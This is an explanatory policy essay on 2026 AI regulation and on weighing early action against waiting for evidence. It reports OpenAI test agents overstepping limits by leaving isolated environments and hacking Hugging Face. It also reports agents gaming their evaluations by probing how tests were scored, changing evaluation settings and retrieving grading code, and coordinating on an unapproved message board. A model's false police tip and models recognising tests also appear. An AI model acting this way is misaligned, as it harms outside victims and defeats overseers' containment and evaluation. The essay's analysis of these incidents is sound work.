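In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Selected organizations could use the model to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, so this ability would otherwise have arrived around November. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

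Amodei drew a stronger conclusion the same month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He called the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable" and said it was time to go beyond disclosure to binding regulation. He had preferred disclosure laws while nobody knew enough about the dangers to write detailed rules, but he thought Mythos Preview had changed this, at least for hacking.

Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe airplanes. Outside evaluators would test every AI model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government inspects. He also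 wanted protections against political favoritism, strong security for model weights, and prompt reports of serious incidents.

Mythos Preview provided evidence for only one of the four tests Amodei proposed, the one for hacking. He wrote that biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI acting on its own might come soon after, so those parts of his proposal were pre-emptive. This seems reasonable, because once a company has to let outsiders test a model for hacking, testing it for other dangers adds relatively little burden. But even the best-known supporter of waiting for evidence did not wait for it on each danger separately.

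### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1604* dates the break-in to about July 11, the weekend before Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). It promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

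Outsiders learned much more on August 26 from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, carried out the investigation. About 1,200 agents in separate environments had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

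InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 3,900 per investigator per day. The investigators must have relied on samples or AI for most of them. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its findings.

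On July 19, after the break-in had become public, five of OpenAI's agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*.

#### From the break-in to pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in mid-September, Amodei gave the break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow AI down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He granted that the break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he thought that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar goals might be able to take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

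He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks, with government help where competition law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

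The break-in supports the first step better than the second. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that critics of the industry blame many of the year's incidents on companies' poor security. If they are right, a rule about how companies isolate and monitor their agents might be enough. The case for slowing down also requires that more capable agents will still behave this way and that security can't keep up. Anthropic and Meta had similar but less severe incidents, which suggests that the behavior is not limited to OpenAI. But OpenAI missed several chances to notice what its agents were doing, so we can't infer much from the break-in about how well competent security would have worked.

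In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into five principles for a law. Three build on Amodei's earlier proposals and would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two are speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a broader requirement to pace the frontier. His June proposal would mainly have let the government block the public release of finished models, whereas these limits would apply during development. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

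He also wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He added that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued when it fails to take reasonable care. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage, and Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

### How the government responded

The first federal response came on June 2, before the break-in. The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that mostly deals with hacking, gave federal agencies 30 days to strengthen their defenses and set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government could coordinate on fixing software flaws. These duties bind the agencies, and opponents of special AI rules also favor this kind of general defense.

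The order's provisions for AI companies are voluntary. Officials had 60 days to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. Under the order, none of this authorizes a mandatory license. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that Trump had revoked President Biden's order, which placed requirements on developers, in January 2025. So the government had given up one source of information 15 months before Mythos Preview appeared.

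#### Export controls

On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

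This was by far the fastest binding action of the year, coming about two months after Mythos Preview. It shows that the US government can stop a model quickly without a new law. But the order applied to one company and gave other developers no published standard to meet. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government stops models because of evidence of danger or for other reasons.

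#### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should:

- monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that models do not hack into other systems;
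- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
- give a committee of independent board members responsibility for overseeing all of this and making sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer responds directly to the summer's incidents, but the accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

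The accord does not rule out later laws. In December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline makes one of the four promises more concrete, but because the agreement is voluntary, it is still much weaker than a law.

#### The bills in Congress

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three stronger bills had been proposed by December 4 (compared in Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

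| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, including for models used only inside a company |
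| Limits on the speed of development | None | None | The regulator may set them |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's November principles. The regulator could limit how quickly a company's models become more capable and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, such as those against Hugging Face. The act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, but it has one Republican backer and is still a discussion draft.

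The table shows where each measure stood in early December.

| Measure | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | Binding in California; New York's and Illinois's start to apply in January 2027 | Frontier developers |
| June order's rules on cyber defense | Binding | Federal agencies |
| June order's early-access framework | Voluntary | Developers that choose to take part |
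| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Binding from June 12 to July 1 | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies that signed |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed | Nobody yet |

### How long did the response take?

Proposals and promises followed each piece of evidence within weeks or months, but no general federal rule had followed by December 5.

| Response | After Mythos Preview (April) | After the break-in (about July 11) |
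|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | About 2 months (Epoch AI) | 46 days (METR) |
| Amodei's call for stronger measures | About 2 months | About 9 weeks |
| Voluntary accord | More than 5 months | 80 days |
| Binding federal action against a developer | About 2 months, for one company | None after 147 days |
| Binding federal rule for developers in general | None after about 8 months | None after 147 days |

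The remaining delay could be much longer. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in March 2027 and Trump signed it at once, most of its rules would apply from September 2028, 29 months after Mythos Preview and 26 months after the break-in. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in those 18 months alone. Models that can now manage tasks of a working week would then manage tasks of about eight working months.

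Amodei's forecast gives an earlier deadline. If he is right about six to 12 months from September 2026, agents could cause enormous damage sometime between March and September 2027. The emergency powers might exist by then, but the ordinary tests and standards would not. His estimate is one person's judgment about a system nobody has built, and companies may improve their security in the meantime. But even if he is a year too pessimistic, most of the SAFE AI Act's rules could still come too late.

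### Did the disclosure laws help?

The disclosure laws contributed little to the year's two main warnings. Anthropic itself announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED said that the break-in became public because the victim noticed it, and that California's law did not require OpenAI to report it.

Other incidents took far longer to come out.

| Event | When it happened | When someone reported it | Delay |
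|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents' failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | September 28, by the research lab Transluce | 123 and 111 days |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | About July 11 | July 16, by Hugging Face; July 21, by OpenAI | 5 and 10 days |
| A Claude model's false tip to a Philadelphia police website | July 18 | October 9, by Anthropic | 83 days |

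Ortutay notes that Transluce did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled other activity it had linked to the company. The false tip did little harm because the website marked it as spam. New York's 72-hour deadline might not have shortened either delay, because a company may not have to report an incident that hurt nobody.

Perhaps the most useful evidence existed well before the break-in. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, according to Jackson and Ford. OpenAI didn't follow it up in time. Basu cites a New York Times report that the company's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the people who could act on the evidence ignored it, more evidence would not have helped.

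This strengthens the case for making companies report near misses. A regulator who heard in May that supposedly isolated agents were communicating would have had no product launch to protect and could have asked OpenAI to investigate. The regulator might also have ignored the report, especially if companies sent thousands of trivial ones. But a rule that required reports only of unauthorized communication between agents and unauthorized access to other people's systems would exclude most of the trivial ones.

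### Were the warnings specific enough?

The break-in was specific enough to support several narrow rules that don't depend on a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. A government could require companies to keep test agents away from outside systems, monitor how those agents communicate, and tell victims quickly when something goes wrong.

Standards for monitoring and disclosure would still take some work to write. On August 6 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis of three of the summer's incidents. The paper places them at Level 2 on IST's scale for loss of control, but treats the standards as open questions. These questions seem much easier to settle than a speed limit on AI development. A regulator can check whether an agent reached a computer it shouldn't have, but it's much harder to say how many months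 should separate one generation of models from the next. The SAFE AI Act leaves such limits to the regulator.

The evidence on hacking was also specific, but it suggested a rule that would not have covered the next problem. Mythos Preview made people worry about what the public might do with a powerful model, so Amodei's June proposal focused on blocking releases. The July break-in came from an internal test, before any question of release arose, so a law that only required approval before release would probably have done nothing to stop it. Amodei's proposal also included incident reports and tests for loss of control, which might have helped.

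This supports people who say that early rules target the wrong danger. It also shows a weakness of regulating on evidence, because each new rule may fit only the last incident. The SAFE AI Act partly avoids this problem by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally, though the tests themselves would also have to be safe.

### Did waiting work?

The best argument that the evidence came in time is that it changed people's minds while the damage was still small. Amodei went from favoring disclosure laws in January to proposing speed limits in November. The bills changed too. A June draft by Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of December's bills would override stronger state laws, and one would allow limits on the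 speed of development. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, so this shift may have lost the bill some Republican support.

Some of this would have happened anyway. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the original FRONTIER Act to July 23, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in. But the bill grew out of the June draft, so the break-in can't have been the reason for writing it. The bill required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and its sponsors presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

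The small amount of damage is also only weak evidence that a warning will always come before a disaster. The agents were mostly trying to find out how their test was scored, and a group with a different goal might have done far more harm. If each incident of this kind has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, the first will probably cause none, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the first ten will.

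People who think the response was too slow can point to a September 16 letter to the Senate from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organizations (ARI, 2026). The groups argued that disclosure would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and they wanted the government to set them and require independent audits. Less than two weeks later, the White House responded to the same incidents with a voluntary accord.

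Waiting for evidence is useful only if somebody then acts on it, and Congress did not pass a law even after a real break-in. Supporters of waiting might reply that the fault lies with Congress, which would hardly have passed a law earlier because of a forecast. That is probably true, but it doesn't justify a strategy that depends on Congress acting.

### Did companies set the terms?

Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, thinks the main problem is who decides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he grants that Amodei probably believes what he writes, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf thinks the government should enforce existing laws more aggressively and not let the industry shape its own regulation.

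Karpf's strongest example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can punish the banks. Evaluators whom a company invites in don't have that government backing. Karpf also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earned a fifth as much would be tempted to apply for one. If they earned the same, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to the one between the failed energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

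METR's work shows that invited outsiders can be useful. It published troubling details about OpenAI's agents in August, and in October it criticized Anthropic's case that its models were safe. But Karpf is right that a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and six days at OpenAI is very different from lasting access. The SAFE AI Act would address much of his objection, because the government would send evaluators whom companies could not refuse. It would not by itself stop those evaluators from leaving for better-paid industry jobs.

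Critics gained more reason for suspicion on October 16, when Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the bill would have required outside evaluations but allowed evaluators to certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how releasing it might cause harm.

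The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI and prevented the Commerce Department from ever setting its own standards for safe models. Hashim thinks it might have made a dangerous model harder to stop, though he praises its rules on security and its treatment of automated AI research. The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in June for the government to have the power to block releases. Anthropic may have been reacting to the export controls, which had just shown it how the government could use such a power against it. That would give it a good reason to want a court involved, but not to want evaluators who certify themselves.

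After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The next month, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas. Outsiders can influence what companies ask for, but only if they know about it, and in this case they found out from a leak.

The harshest criticism came on November 18, in a statement that the Center for AI Safety organized. Its signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

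The many signatures don't show how dangerous Anthropic's models are, and the signers probably disagree about what the government should do, since they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. But the organizers also pointed out that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Amodei answers such criticism by saying that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Even if that is true, Anthropic was free to withdraw its promise to pause, and it did so two months before it restricted Mythos Preview.

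## How should policymakers weigh acting early against waiting?

Policymakers can compare acting early with waiting by estimating the downsides of each if dangerous AI comes soon and if it comes late. The better choice depends on how likely dangerous AI is in the next few years and how likely a clear warning is to come in time to act on it. Measures that make a timely warning more likely impose a small enough burden to be worth taking under most forecasts. Limiting the speed of AI development or halting it is harder to justify because the burden is much larger if the danger is far off, though triggers and expiry dates can reduce it.

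### A simple model

Suppose a government can either adopt a broad rule now or wait for a warning and then adopt a targeted one. Let `p` be the chance that dangerous AI arrives within three years, `L` the loss that early action would prevent, and `C` the cost of early action. If the government waits, let `w` be the chance that a clear warning comes in time for a targeted rule, and `c` the cost of that rule. Early action then costs `C`, and the expected cost of waiting is

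`p(1 − w)L + pwc`

Policymakers who wait face either the loss from dangerous AI that arrives without a timely warning or, if the warning does come in time, the cost of a targeted rule.

With invented values of 100 for `L`, 10 for `C` and 2 for `c`, early action costs 10. If `p` is 0.3 and `w` is 0.8, waiting costs 6.5, so the government should wait. Lowering `w` to 0.5 raises the cost of waiting to 15.3, so the government should act early. The table shows the cost of waiting for other values.

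| Chance of dangerous AI (`p`) | `w` = 0.2 | `w` = 0.5 | `w` = 0.8 | Value of `w` at which waiting costs the same as acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 24.1 | 15.3 | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 48.2 | 30.6 | 13.0 | 0.85 |

At a `p` of 0.1, waiting is better for any `w` above zero. At higher values of `p`, the choice also depends on `w`, which people overlook when they argue only about dates. Someone who puts `p` at 0.6 and `w` at 0.9 should wait, because waiting costs 7.1. With `p` at only 0.2 but `w` at 0.3, waiting costs 14.1, so it is better to act now.

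For a warning to be timely, the evidence has to appear and the government has to respond before the harm occurs. If each has a 90% chance, `w` is 0.81. If the government has only a 50% chance of responding in time, `w` falls to 0.45, which reverses the decision when `p` is 0.3. The evidence appeared in 2026, but Congress had passed no general rule by December, so the government's response seems to be the less likely of the two.

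The model can also be used to estimate the value of preparation. Raising `w` from 0.5 to 0.8 saves 8.8 when `p` is 0.3, almost as much as the broad rule costs, and 2.9 when `p` is 0.1. If the preparations cost 1, both optimists and pessimists should want them.

#### What the model leaves out

The broad rule might not work. If it prevented only half the loss, `L` would be 50, and waiting with a `w` of 0.5 would cost 7.8 instead of 15.3. The rule could also prevent less of the loss if a rival country built the dangerous system anyway. It might also delay useful technology. If that raised `C` to 20, waiting would again be better.

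These omissions make early action look better than it is, but two of the model's assumptions do the same for waiting. The first is that the targeted rule always works. The second is that the warning itself does no damage, but a warning could be an attack that shuts down hospitals.

The answer also depends heavily on the invented values. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 100, someone with a `p` of 0.1 should act unless `w` was above 0.9. People who think AI could cause human extinction may therefore favor early action even if they think powerful AI is unlikely to arrive soon.

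### Option value

A simple comparison of costs and benefits can miss the value of keeping a choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that people should be more reluctant to do something irreversible if they could learn more by waiting. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

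Suppose the road is worth 10, and the forest will be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances. On average the forest is worth 8, so building the road now gains 2. If planners wait until they know the forest's value, they build only when it is worth 0, and gain 5 on average. They should therefore wait if the delay costs less than 3. Economists call this extra gain from waiting quasi-option value. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, notes in its account of cost-benefit analysis that this value exists only if people can learn something while they wait.

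Both sides of the AI debate can argue for keeping options open. Delaying the release of a model's weights preserves options, but a law can also be hard to undo. A new regulator hires staff who want to keep their jobs, established companies may come to like a rule that burdens their competitors, and Congress can be as slow to repeal a law as to pass one.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a pollution policy with both kinds of irreversibility: stopping the pollutant has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion, and the pollution takes decades to clear. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favors the policy by $500 million. In this example, the government could instead wait ten years and learn whether the harm per ton is half the current estimate or one and a half times it.

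| Case | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution clears at 2% a year | Wait | $87 million |
| Pollution clears at 1% a year | Act now | $162 million |
| Pollution clears at 2% a year, and the harm is either zero or twice the estimate | Wait | $506 million |

In the last result, waiting is more attractive even though the worst case is worse, because a government that waits can still adopt the policy after bad news and saves $2 billion after good news. With AI, the government might not be able to act after bad news, because the news could be the catastrophe itself or Congress could take too long. The option to act later is then worth much less.

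In June 2026 Amodei said that the measures he had supported until then, such as disclosure laws, chip export controls and collecting data on jobs, "preserve optionality". Disclosure laws also give a legislature better information when it decides.

### How much risk is worth taking?

How large a loss a government should accept depends on what AI could offer in return. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones studies this trade-off with standard economic models. He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone.

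The result depends on `γ`, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if `γ` is 1, a quarter as much if `γ` is 2, and an eighth as much if `γ` is 3.

In Jones's first model, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. With a `γ` of 1, society should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a `γ` of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, society should stop at once with either `γ`. Jones made up the two risk levels, and no forecaster could reliably tell them apart, so a government can't use this model to decide what to do.

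His second model has a single risk at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| `γ` | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When `γ` is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already well off gain little from more consumption. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because extra years don't lose value in this way. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on AI's medical benefits, which are very uncertain and could take a long time to arrive.

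Jones's model also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it, which Houlden's 2024 extension adds. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in how the extension calculated the best pauses, and with the new code, pausing is the better choice in some cases.

#### Spending on safety

A government can also reduce the risk without slowing AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

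Jones's main case assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing the risk. Across 10 million simulations with other values, the best level of spending averaged 8.1%. Both figures count only the benefits to people alive today.

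In a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on AI safety was zero, mostly because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody knows how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk, and a field with few experienced researchers probably couldn't use 8% of GDP well. But even 0.1% of GDP would be about $85 per American a year. The results are a better reason to find out whether more spending works than to adopt any particular budget.

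#### Bostrom on timing

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), reaches a conclusion more favorable to AI. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive today will otherwise die. The paper counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On those assumptions, launching it immediately increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

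The 97% figure is the highest risk of death at which average lifespan still goes up, but few people would accept a 97% chance of immediate death for a 3% chance of a very long life. Bostrom notes that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying now, and his later models account for this reluctance.

The more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. If the starting risk is `p0` and it declines at a continuous rate `r`, the best delay in years is

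`t = (1/r) × ln(p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1))`

where `m0` is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and `m1` the rate afterward (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows Bostrom's results.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
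| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in AI risk outweighs the additional deaths from other causes. The best delay is therefore short if safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often also if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

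Bostrom's choice of death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He assumes 2.5% of people die each year, but he also says 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The constant 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. With 0.8% in his formula, a starting risk of 20% that declines by 10% a year justifies a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true delay would be a little shorter because the people alive today will die at higher rates as they age.

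Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing, and his case for the pause is stronger. In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, then slows as they run out of easy improvements. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is about nine months. It rises to about 16 months if the death rate during the pause falls to 1 in 1,400.

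Collecting evidence through incident reports and outside tests barely delays AI, so neither Jones nor Bostrom gives a reason to avoid it. Their work mainly concerns long halts, which could lead to a great many earlier deaths if AI would extend people's lives. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

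### Using forecasts that disagree by decades

If one forecaster expects powerful AI in 2027 and another expects it in 2050, it is better for policymakers to decide how much weight each forecaster deserves and combine their probabilities than to plan for the midpoint in the late 2030s. Neither forecaster thinks that date especially likely, and planning for it means doing little now.

In the model, `p` is the chance of dangerous AI, which can differ from the chance of powerful AI. If powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving within three years, and an 80% chance of being dangerous if it arrives without new rules, `p` is 0.4. AI could also be dangerous without being powerful in Amodei's sense, for example by being very good at hacking and mediocre at everything else. So even someone who expects powerful AI in 2050 should not set `p` at zero.

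The chance of a timely warning also differs between forecasts, because faster progress leaves less time to respond. Suppose the forecaster who expects powerful AI early puts `p` at 0.4 and `w` at 0.4, and the one who expects it late puts them at 0.04 and 0.9. The expected loss from waiting is 24.3 under the first forecast and 0.5 under the second. If both deserve equal weight, the average loss is 12.4, so the government should act early. Averaging `p` and `w` first would give 0.22 and 0.65, and an expected loss of only 8.0, which would wrongly favor waiting. With these numbers, acting early is better if the early forecast deserves at least 40% of the weight.

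Few legislators could defend choosing a 35% probability that powerful AI will arrive soon over a 45% one. They can make the exact figure matter less by choosing measures that would help if it arrived soon and impose little burden if it arrived late. They can also plan to revisit the decision, since some forecasters moved their dates by a year or more within a few months in 2026.

### Comparing the measures

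The table gives rough judgments of six measures that people have proposed.

| Measure | Cost if dangerous AI comes late | Benefit if it comes soon | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Low; mostly staff time | Makes a timely warning more likely | Easy |
| Evaluator capacity | Low; salaries and computing power | Makes warnings more reliable and strict rules enforceable | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild |
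| Model security | Moderate, but also protects against ordinary theft | High, because nobody can recall a stolen model | Easy, though the money is gone |
| Licensing | Moderate to high; delays releases and may favor large companies | High if the tests detect the danger | Hard once an agency and license holders depend on it |
| Speed limits | High; delay benefits and may give up a lead | High if rivals also slow down and researchers use the time well | Easy to lift, but a lost lead may not return |
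| Halt | Very high | Possibly the highest, if it holds worldwide | Hard; it could become permanent or collapse suddenly |

Incident reporting and hiring evaluators are the easiest measures to defend, because they raise `w` and a government would need them for almost any stricter rule. They are also cheap. Five hundred evaluators earning $400,000 each would cost $200 million a year, or about 60 cents per American. It takes years to recruit and train people who can assess a frontier model, so a government that waits for a crisis to hire them will probably be too late.

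Security costs more but doesn't depend on a forecast either. The case for licensing is less clear. A license that companies can get only by meeting safety standards is more flexible than a ban, and Bostrom thinks it might be better in theory, but he doubts that anyone could specify the standards precisely enough. Amodei's experience with Anthropic's own safety rules supports this doubt. He says a fixed list of requirements is very likely to leave a company spending 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter. Licensing makes sense for dangers that tests can reliably identify, which may include hacking, but a general license would need better tests than anyone has now.

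Justifying speed limits or halts requires much more confidence that powerful AI will arrive early, or that the loss would be very large. How a pause ends also matters. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He worries that a strictly enforced international ban might never end, since nobody could continue the work. With a loosely enforced ban, the least cooperative countries would carry on alone. A short agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the largest data centers were idle, would partly avoid both problems.

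### Triggers and expiry dates

A legislature can pass a law now whose strict parts take effect only when specified evidence appears. This gives an if-then commitment legal force and removes most of the delay between the evidence appearing and the strict rules taking effect.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that clear evidence appears, but only a 50% chance that Congress then acts in time. Then `w` is 0.4, and with a `p` of 0.3 the expected loss from waiting is 18.2. A trigger that raised the chance of acting in time to 90% would raise `w` to 0.72 and cut the expected loss to 8.8. If the trigger imposed a targeted rule, false alarms in a fifth of the cases where AI was not dangerous would add only about 0.3. A trigger for a broad halt would need to be much more reliable, because a false alarm would cause a much larger loss.

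Bostrom's model of safety tests supports making the decision depend on evidence. He compares developers who set a launch date in advance with developers who can respond to test results. In one scenario, testing delays the launch by a year and a half on average and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing improves the overall outcome in both, but only if the people in charge act on the results.

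A trigger could be a test score, an incident such as a model breaking into outside computers, or an estimate that AI research has sped up beyond a certain rate. Any of these can fail. For example, a company can train a model to score just below a threshold, a model can recognize that it is being tested, and an estimate of research speed depends on records that the company controls. A danger is less likely to go undetected if policymakers use more than one kind of trigger.

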